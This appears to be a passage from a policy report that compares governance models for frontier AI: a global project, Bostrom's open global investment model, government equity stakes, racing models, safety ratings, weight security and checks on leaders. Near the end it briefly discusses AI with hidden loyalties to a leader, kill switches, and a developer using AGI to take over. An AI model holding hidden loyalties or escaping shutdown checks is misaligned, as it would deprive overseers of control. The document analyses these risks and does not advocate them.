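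No global body has a mandate to build frontier AI. The UN has created a scientific panel to provide "neutral, evidence-based assessments" of AI's opportunities and risks, according to African Eye Report's *5th General Assembly*. It has also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss common rules, and its first meeting is planned for July 2026. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggested that the Dialogue work towards a shared framework for testing frontier models, which others would still build.

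China has gone further and founded a new organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Eight more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*). In November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and said that China had ratified the agreement (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). The US is not a member.

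WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC, a regional communications body. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that China also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. WAICO may win China influence and customers, but it gives its members no control over Chinese models.

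At the founding conference, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But in September 2025 the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

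### Would a global project end the race?

A global project has the best claim to legitimacy of any candidate. The founders of MacAskill's coalition represent a small minority of the world's people, while a global project could include nearly every government. Many of those governments are dictatorships, however, so their citizens would have no say in who represented them.

The larger benefit would be more time for safety work. A project without rivals could take years over it, whereas a lead over China might allow only a couple of months, according to the speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that other countries would also have less reason to sabotage the project, because a state that shares in it has less to fear from it.

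These benefits disappear if somebody can cheat. A cap on computing power gives inspectors a clear limit to enforce, as the ban on national enrichment plants proposed in 1946 would have, but the cap would have to fall as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years to block models of the same ability, and many more organisations could exceed it. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate from 2023 that perhaps 30 organisations could assemble enough chips for a leading model. If each had an independent 2% chance per year of secretly breaking the rules, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 45%.

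Supporters can reply that detection need not be perfect, because a cheater would start far behind the joint project and would have to hide a large number of chips. This is a good reply while the project is advancing. But if it paused for several years to work on safety, as its founders wanted, a cheater could catch up, so the monopoly would be least secure during the pause.

The planners of 1946 also relied on a technology that did not exist yet. They hoped to "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb, but this proved impractical. AI plans could fail in the same way if they depend on chips that report or block forbidden training runs.

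The risk of stalemate depends partly on the project's voting rules. It would make sense to require broad agreement to train a model but not to enforce the rules. If every major power had to approve a new training run, a deadlock would stop it, which is the safe result if the model might be dangerous. But the project could not act against a member that cheated if every major power could also veto punishment. Wallace's point about the Baruch Plan still applies, because no voting rule can force the US or China to comply.

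Governments could also aim for something less ambitious than a single global project. ICT4Peace (2026) prefers the example of banking after the 2008 financial crisis, when countries kept control of their own banks but agreed on stricter standards for those whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. Governments might be able to agree on common safety standards for the most powerful models in the same way. These standards would reduce racing, but they would not prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead.

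Democracies would have to make real concessions to bring China in. China would want a say over the AI's values and a share of its benefits, and the resulting economic gains could help its government stay in power. To limit the security risk, MAGIC would let every member join the ban but allow only selected scientists to work on the most sensitive research. China would be unlikely to accept this if most of those scientists were Western. A Soviet physicist raised a similar concern in 1946, predicting that the proposed international authority would in practice be American. The best argument for the concessions is that China will otherwise have its own powerful AI with no foreign oversight.

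Finally, a global project would be a single point of failure, like a single Western one, but with no independent developer left anywhere to respond. The 1946 planners worried that the authority itself might collapse, and wanted to spread its plants among several countries so that none would be left far ahead. An AI project could spread its data centres in the same way. This would protect members from being dominated after a breakdown, but it would also give each of them a good starting point for a new race.

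None of this looks likely without a shock. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) suggests that an AI crisis could briefly make agreement possible, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety in 1986. But the main agreements reached within months of Chernobyl covered early warning and emergency help, and countries kept their reactors. The Baruch Plan asked for much more, and it failed even though the bombing of Hiroshima had happened only the year before.

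## Companies with shareholders worldwide: Bostrom's proposal

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies keep building AGI, by which he means AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security, while people, pension funds and governments everywhere can buy their shares. This is meant to give the rest of the world a stake without the treaty that a global project would need, which few governments want. Companies already work roughly this way, so the proposal is partly an argument against nationalising them. Bostrom is not strongly committed to it and wants people to compare it with the alternatives.

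### The five elements

1. Wide international shareholding: anyone can buy shares, including governments and citizens of countries that the US considers rivals, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities that work for all of humanity would own a significant portion.
2. Protection against expropriation: the host government promises not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or make foreigners sell. The company makes seizure harder by keeping some data centres and intellectual property abroad.
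3. Stronger corporate governance: the board meets more often than a normal board and has its own resources for oversight. The company may also be a public benefit corporation.
4. A government framework for responsible development: the host government sets safety standards and can block a product, vet staff or halt work on more advanced models.
5. International agreements where feasible: these could range from common safety rules to non-aggression pacts.

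Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. If there were one, governments could help it gain a large lead by subsidising it, keeping chips from its competitors and letting it take them over. That lead would give it time to pause for safety work, but it would also make the company the kind of single winner that worries Davidson and Hadshar. Having several companies would be closer to the present situation, and investors could protect themselves by buying shares in all of them.

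### How it compares with the other models

| Model | Who has a stake | Who pays | Main weakness, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Anyone who can buy shares | Mostly private investors | The poor have little influence, and the host country gets most of the tax |
| Manhattan Project | One country | Its government | It excludes 95.8% of the world's people and could concentrate power |
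| CERN | Member governments | Those governments | It would be slow to set up and hard to secure against spies |
| Intelsat | Member governments, roughly in proportion to their investment | Those governments | It needs a treaty and gives private investors no reason to defend it |

Bostrom compares inclusiveness using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that share ownership worldwide scores 0.90 to 0.92. A US national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because nobody else would have any.

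The ranking reverses if we compare the largest share that any 1% of the world's population could own. If Americans owned a project equally, that share would be about 24%. But the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger fraction of its company shares. Open investment would therefore spread ownership across more countries but leave more of it with the very rich.

Bostrom argues that people protect what they own, so if politicians and business leaders in many countries held shares in the company, they would have a personal reason to oppose seizing or sabotaging it. He admits that China would probably still run its own project, though perhaps with less urgency.

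Shares would have to be worth a great deal to prevent sabotage. In the earlier example, a follower facing a dangerous project expected to lose 100 points if the leader dominated it. With the same odds and the same penalty for striking, it would hold off only if its shares reduced that loss to below about 42 points. Dividends might offset some of the harm of domination, but they would not restore a country's independence.

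The proposal's greatest strength is practicality, especially if AGI is only a few years away. Governments would not have to negotiate a treaty, set up an organisation or find hundreds of billions of dollars, and the companies' leaders would have less reason to resist. Bostrom also expects events to move too fast for regulators to write rules for each new problem, so a lot would depend on the judgement of the people in charge. He suggests that officials might meet the company regularly, work inside it or sit on an oversight board. But closer involvement could make it easier for the government to take over the company, so investors would need stronger guarantees.

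### What 2% of a company would buy

Suppose a country's public funds own 2% of a leading AI company. That is large but realistic, since Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Anthropic's offering price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), so a 2% stake would cost $30 billion.

The country would have a claim on 2% of the profits. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%, which implies an operating profit of about $7.4 billion a year. The country's 2% would be $148 million, or about 0.5% of what it paid. Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends, so for now the country could profit only if the share price rose. If AGI one day brought the company $1 trillion a year in profit, the country's 2% would be $20 billion a year.

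The number of votes depends on the company's share classes. Bostrom gives an example, which he says is only illustrative, in which Class A shares carry one vote, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000. Everyone could buy Class A, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two. Suppose 90% of the shares are Class A, 9% are Class B and 1% are Class C:

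| Voting system | Country's share of profits | Country's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 2% | 2% |
| Bostrom's classes, if the country holds Class A | 2% | 0.17% |
| Bostrom's classes, if the country holds Class B | 2% | 1.7% |
| Anthropic, if the country holds Class A | 2% | 1% or slightly more |

In Bostrom's example, the owners of the Class C shares would hold 1% of the stock but 85% of the votes. He wants both profits and votes to be widely distributed, but the example shows how easily votes can be distributed differently from profits.

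At Anthropic, even the 1% would rarely matter, because the founders control 50.1% of the general vote and would lose only if they were divided. Dario Amodei owned roughly 2% of the company before the offering, according to Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026). He would have about the same claim on profits as the country in this example, but he and his six co-founders can outvote the country.

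The country's one other power would be to sue. Bostrom notes that foreign governments could do this if a public benefit corporation neglected its mission. In Delaware, owning $2 million worth of shares is enough to bring such a case against a listed company. But directors generally win if they made an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could defend, so the country would struggle to overturn a decision to train a risky model.

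### Wealth and the reward for founders

Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less under a US national project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them, and taxes on the profits would pay for public services.

This has limited benefit because poor countries have less to invest. A 2% stake would cost about $5,400 per person in Norway and $21 per person in India. If each country bought one and the company later made $1 trillion a year, the stake would earn about $3,600 a year for each Norwegian and $14 for each Indian. Under MacAskill's joint project, countries in good standing would instead get some equity free, half of it in proportion to population.

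Bostrom also considers whether distribution would matter if AGI made the world unimaginably rich, since someone with 1,000 galaxies could make everyone else rich by giving away a thousandth of their wealth. He doesn't rely on this argument, because that wealth may never come, the rich may become less generous, and many people care about how much they have compared with others. A government deciding today whether to race is also more likely to trust shares it owns than a stranger's future charity.

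One LessWrong reader objected that the plan would reward people who had made the world more dangerous. They had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of about $1 billion because they didn't want to endorse another AI company. Anthropic's value has since risen about 1,500-fold, though new share issues would have diluted an early investor's stake. Bostrom replied that governments should be reluctant to punish people retroactively for investing under the existing rules. He said governments could still add a higher tax band, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as the total rate stayed well below 100%.

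### Shareholders who want speed

Another reader feared that the profit motive would corrupt AGI companies as it had corrupted tobacco and fossil fuel companies. Bostrom answered that officials and charity executives also abuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. Regulators could still forbid harmful products. He also expects shareholders to care about more than profit, since AGI would affect so much of their lives.

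The largest shareholders may also have a financial reason to be careful. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that big asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds have trillions of dollars invested in frontier AI and also own shares in nearly every other large company. Such a fund gains little when one AI company beats another, and would lose heavily in a disaster that damaged the whole economy. But it needs votes to act on that interest. Anthropic's founders are protected from cautious shareholders as well as impatient ones, so the company cannot easily answer both the complaint that investors will push for speed and the complaint that investors have no control.

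Even if votes were widely distributed, fund managers would cast many of them. Bostrom cites a finding that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. He compares this to citizens electing representatives, but pension savers rarely choose a fund for its views on AI safety.

### Seizure by the host government

Bostrom trusts American property law more than American treaties. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and foreign partners then have no remedy in US courts. In 1944 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that their countries would continue full atomic cooperation after the war, but Congress ended it in 1946. By contrast, the Constitution guarantees shareholders, including foreign ones, compensation if the government takes their property.

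One of Bostrom's own examples shows why compensation may not be enough. In 1877 the US took the Black Hills from the Sioux in violation of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back. A country that bought shares to gain a say over AGI would be in a similar position if it received only money.

A government can also deny foreign shareholders the benefits their shares were meant to secure without taking the shares themselves. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and Qatar had already invested in Anthropic when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. The funds kept their investments, but citizens of both countries lost access to Fable until July.

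Bostrom therefore suggests physical safeguards as well. Several countries would send regular coded messages to the company's American data centres, which would shut down if too few arrived. Unlike MacAskill's kill switches, these safeguards would not let one country stop the project alone. Suppose there are nine countries and six must withhold their messages to cause a shutdown. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so for a bad reason in a given year, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about one in a million, compared with 37% if any one country could cause it. But the system would also be slower when a shutdown was needed, because six governments would have to agree before the US found a way around it.

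Another reader asked what would stop a company from using AGI to take over the world. Bostrom replied that a dangerous project would need the approval of both the company and the host government, whereas a national project needs only the government's. This double veto should help stop a reckless training run or product. It would help much less after a company gained a decisive lead, because the government might no longer be able to enforce its refusal.

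### How far companies and governments have moved

Anthropic's stock-market listing is a clear step towards wider ownership. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company reserved up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. But the offering raised $81.3 billion, only about 5% of the company's value, so the reserved shares were at most about 1% of the company. Other people can now buy shares on the market. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Wiredesk.

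Progress on the other elements is mixed. Anthropic's trust, which can choose most of the directors, goes further than ordinary corporate governance. The government's framework still relies heavily on voluntary testing and an unenforced commitment, and no treaty protects foreign shareholders. Protection against the host government has probably weakened since Bostrom wrote. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) lists political risk among the main points of Anthropic's filing.

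American politicians have meanwhile become interested in public ownership. On 5 June President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a plan, which Anthropic had not joined, for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting in July that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to a US fund. At Anthropic's offering price, 5% of the company would be worth $75 billion, or about $220 per American.

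Senator Sanders's bill would go much further. Companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue would have to give half their shares to a federal fund, which Sanders expects to be worth about $7 trillion, Quartz (2026) reports. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. Tom's Hardware says the plan includes $1,000 dividends. Paying every American that much each year would cost about $340 billion, nearly 5% of the fund. If the companies paid no dividends, as Anthropic plans, the fund would have to sell shares to raise the money and would gradually lose its votes.

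Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. But a stake would also give the government a reason to go easy on the companies it regulates, a conflict raised by Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If the government owned 5% of Anthropic and blocking a model cut the share price by 20%, the public fund would lose $15 billion. The prospect of such a loss would weaken the government's half of Bostrom's double veto. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want this kind of insurance against regulation and competition.

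Bostrom's model allows the host government to own shares, so a voluntary 5% stake would be compatible with it. Sanders's tax would not be, because it would halve every investor's holding, leaving a foreign fund that owned 2% of a company with 1%. Both plans would share the gains more widely among Americans, but neither would give shares to anyone abroad.

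## Safety incentives and checks on power compared across the cases

Nearly every plan so far assumes that competition makes developers careless and that fewer or friendlier competitors would be safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this assumption mathematically. The model is old and very simple, but the same few formulas apply to companies, states and a single consortium.

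### How racing lowers safety

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters more than risk-taking, because skimping on safety can raise a team's *c* − *s* by at most 1.

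A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, three things follow:

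- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
- Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains ε*se*/µ.
- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

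With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If one team cut its safety from 0.50 to 0.49, it would gain 0.005 in expected payoff from better odds of winning and lose the same amount from a riskier AI, so it has no reason to change. If enmity fell to one half, both teams would choose complete safety.

The result changes if every team knows the others' capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.8 means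 20%. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead allows more safety. It counts against Cowen's hope that the companies will finish level, because teams that are exactly tied take no precautions.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
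| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. The last column probably fits frontier companies best because they can test each other's public models, though they can't see each other's private models.

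In the model, mergers or better relations would reduce the danger from several competing companies. With two states, the number of teams can't fall further without a joint project, but enmity is probably higher. When no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, the danger depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so two states with full enmity are as dangerous as four companies with half as much. If the US merged three companies into one national project and this doubled the enmity between it and a single Chinese project, the danger would stay the same. Proposals to give outsiders a share of the benefits, such as Bostrom's, are meant to lower enmity rather than the number of teams.

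A single consortium has no rivals to race, so it chooses complete safety, which reduces the risk to zero on the assumption that enough precautions always work. But a consortium that did not know how to align superintelligence could still cause a disaster.

### What newer models change

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), companies choose how fast to move through a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety researchers more time.

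A company will accept another month of delay only if it removes enough danger. Gan calculates that threshold as *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three companies, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If the companies decided together, the threshold would be only 0.25%, because they would count all the danger and none could gain by overtaking the others.

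| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Common speed limit | 69 months | 6% |
| Common speed limit, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that three companies would race that hard. The common speed limit is also extreme, since the companies would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on making AI more capable.

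The comparison between policies is more useful. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the companies would use the rest to race faster. Gan therefore expects the White House commitment, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before. One company's restraint also achieves much less than a rule for everyone, which limits what Anthropic's delay can achieve.

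Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about companies that can watch and respond to each other. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. If the firms stay level, their profits grow faster when both race, but a disaster would end all profits. Both firms do better keeping pace with safety research than racing forever if the effective yearly risk from racing exceeds (1 − *g*) times the yearly growth in profits at full speed. For example, if profits grow 4% a year at full speed and *g* is one half, the threshold is a 2% yearly risk.

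When the risk is low, only racing is stable, and when it is high, only pacing is. At intermediate levels both are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Companies whose leaders believe their own warnings might therefore slow down without government intervention, but one leader who dismisses the danger could prevent this.

The two models lead to different conclusions about transparency. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes teams take more risks, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that when firms cannot monitor each other well and the risk is high, each waits for the other to stop first. The newer of the two models fits the present better, since companies can change speed in response to what they see. Its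 result supports putting evaluators inside every company and suggests that Kokotajlo's case for disclosure applies to racing as well as to mistakes.

People may also race for reasons beyond a calculation of risk and reward. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. The researchers varied the maximum risk between 10% and 90%, and concluded that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices. Volunteers are very different from governments, but many politicians also express a fear of falling behind China.

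### Are public or private owners safer?

No government has built a frontier model, so the evidence has to come from other industries. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares how public and private facilities comply with two American environmental laws. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. It controls for factors such as facility size, past violations, local income and differences between states.

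| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely |
| Serious breach of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely |
| Breaches of drinking-water health rules | 14% more |
| Breaches of drinking-water testing and reporting rules | 29% more |
| Fine after a Clean Air Act breach | About 20% less likely |

The percentages are relative to the average facility. In absolute terms, the differences under the Clean Air Act are small, about one percentage point for each kind of breach. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility the Act covers, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

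Their explanation matters more for AI than the numbers do. A regulator can fine a company or close it down, but a fine on a public agency is paid with public money, and the Environmental Protection Agency could not realistically shut down the US Navy. Public agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions and regulatory disputes over its Tellico Dam, then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law. A national AGI project could seek a similar exemption and would probably have a stronger claim of urgency.

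Other parts of the explanation apply less well to AI. Public utilities break rules partly because they struggle to get money for improvements, and a government AI project with trillions of dollars would not have that problem. The private facilities also had a regulator that could punish them. Frontier AI companies have no comparable regulator yet, so the study supports choosing regulated companies over a government project much more than it supports choosing unregulated ones.

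*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) examines how commercial pressure affects reactor safety. Around 2000, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that sold electricity on the open market. Hausman compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at those the utilities kept. Many of the sellers were already private, so the study is more a test of market exposure than of public versus private ownership.

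Hausman found that under the new owners, reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and workers were exposed to less radiation, although the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Critics had feared that these owners would cut corners. Other researchers found that the reactor sales raised generation by 10 percentage points. A company that sells power on the market loses a lot of money when an accident shuts its reactor, so it has a reason to maintain the plant well.

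Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods and found much smaller effects. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect on emergency shutdowns was not statistically significant. Hausman published a reply to their criticisms. Commercial pressure probably did not make these reactors more dangerous, and may have made them a little safer.

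Frontier companies have a similar incentive to avoid problems that lead to a shutdown. Anthropic, for example, lost more than two weeks of sales of its best model when the government intervened in June. But AI companies make money by releasing something new every few months, whereas a reactor makes money by running steadily. Hausman also stresses that the result depends on a strict regulator able to close unsafe plants, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of the worst accidents. A reactor's owners bear only part of the damage from a meltdown, and an AI company's owners would bear an even smaller share of the damage from losing control of a superintelligence.

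### How independent experts rate the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the companies' safety practices. In July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Max Tegmark, who called Amodei's strategy a suicide race, co-founded the institute, but the experts came from outside it and graded independently.

| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
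|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Existential safety covers companies' plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, and none got better than a D+. Among the companies, the ratings favour Anthropic, but its C+ is a poor grade for an organisation that might gain a decisive lead. The experts used evidence collected up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face or Anthropic's delay.

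The ratings also contain some evidence of racing. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when an AI model approaches a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause this year, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. This matches what the models of racing predict for a company that fears both a disaster and losing the race.

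The index also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer tracker that rates how models behave as agents. It reports large differences between leading models, with open-weight models doing worst. The developers closest behind the American leaders mostly publish their weights, so this is some reason to want the present leaders to stay ahead, though it is little evidence on whether any of them deserves a decisive lead.

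### Protecting the weights

RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each would probably stop. The last column below is a rough judgement of who could reach each level.

| Level | Attacker it would probably stop | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Almost any company |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | A well-run company |
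| 3 | A criminal gang or a malicious employee, with the equivalent of ten experts, several months and $1 million | A frontier company that makes security a priority |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence service, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million | A frontier company at great expense, probably with government help |
| 5 | Such a service's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | Nobody yet, and probably only a project with help from national security agencies |

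A developer close to a decisive lead would be a top-priority target for rivals' intelligence services, so it would need level 5 security. This favours government help, though not necessarily government ownership.

International projects are harder to protect from theft. MacAskill's would run data centres in several countries, and a spy would need to get into only one. MAGIC would employ scientists from rival states, some of whom would presumably report to their own governments, though a member state with full access would have less need to steal. Bostrom's company would keep some of its intellectual property abroad to discourage seizure, which would also give thieves more targets.

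None of RAND's security levels protects a developer from the government of the country it works in. Mutual deterrence works better if projects stay below level 5, the highest level.

### Dismissing the leader, seeing inside and switching off

Formally, a chief executive is the easiest leader to dismiss. Four of Anthropic's directors could dismiss theirs in one meeting, and OpenAI's directors did so in 2023, although the dismissal lasted only four days. Removing a US president before the next election requires a majority of the House to impeach and two-thirds of the Senate to convict, and the Senate has never convicted a president. Partners in an allied project could not remove the American president. At most, they could help block the project's decisions or vote to hire a different company.

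Outsiders can currently see inside companies mainly because the companies let them, though that is starting to change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. In a national project, the executive branch would decide what members of Congress and outside evaluators could see. An allied or global project has an advantage here because each member could send its own staff and would have its own reasons to listen to them.

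The US government has shown that it can get a company's models taken offline within hours. Three bills before Congress would strengthen this power. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones, and one would require approval before any release. In a national project, the president could order a shutdown, but Congress could probably force one only by cutting off the project's funding, which takes far longer. In the coalition MacAskill proposes, the allies would have kill switches, provided the US accepted them and did not reach them before the allies could use them.

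These three powers work best when different people hold them. If a regulated company holds the lead, its board can dismiss the chief executive, independent evaluators can see the models, and the government can shut them down. A chief executive would have to get around all three to stay in control. In a national project, the president would direct the project's head, the officials who classify its findings and the forces guarding its computers. Congress and the courts could still intervene, but they would need information from people who work for the president.

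AI loyal to a leader, AI with hidden loyalties, or sole access to the best models would weaken the checks on a company, a government or a consortium. But a consortium's leader would at least have to deceive or replace people from several countries.

### The ten cases side by side

The table applies the five questions from the start to each case. Its entries are judgements, mostly about what would happen in a situation nobody has yet faced.

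| Case | Would it slow down at a cost to itself? | Can it protect the weights? | Who could stop its leaders once the lead was decisive? | Who has a say? | Is it feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company leads | Only a little, because of rivals and bills | Not from top intelligence services | The board, if staff and AI obey it | Founders, directors and some investors | Yes, with little change |
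| Companies restrain themselves, as in 2026 | Anthropic did for six weeks, and OpenAI grew more cautious after accidents | Same as above | Nobody outside with clear authority | The companies | Yes, it happened |
| Aschenbrenner's US project | Perhaps, if well ahead of China | Best chance of reaching level 5 | Congress, courts and officials who refuse orders | American voters | Only after a shock |
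| Nobody leads, because rivals threaten sabotage | Yes, if the threats are believable | Deliberately not too well | Rival states, before the lead is decisive | Governments able to carry out sabotage | Doubtful, because red lines are hard to see |
| Several Western projects | Less than one project would, unless regulators set the pace | Possibly level 4 or 5 with state help | Rival projects, if none is far ahead | Companies and American voters | Yes, it is close to the present |
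| A private company under government orders | It must, if officials know of the danger | Better than a company alone | The government, if it acts in time | American voters, indirectly | Yes, as in June 2026 |
| Amodei's group of democracies | For as long as its lead over China lasts | Better than a company alone | Mainly US institutions, since an allied chip embargo would come too late | Voters in member states, above all Americans | Partly in place |
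| MacAskill's allied project | Yes, but China may keep racing | Well, but at many sites | Allies could delay the US but probably not stop it | Nine founders, with the US dominant | Only if the US sees a large benefit |
| A global project such as MAGIC | Yes, unless somebody cheats | Hard with rivals on the staff | Member states, if no member controls the site | Nearly all governments, including dictatorships | Very unlikely without a shock |
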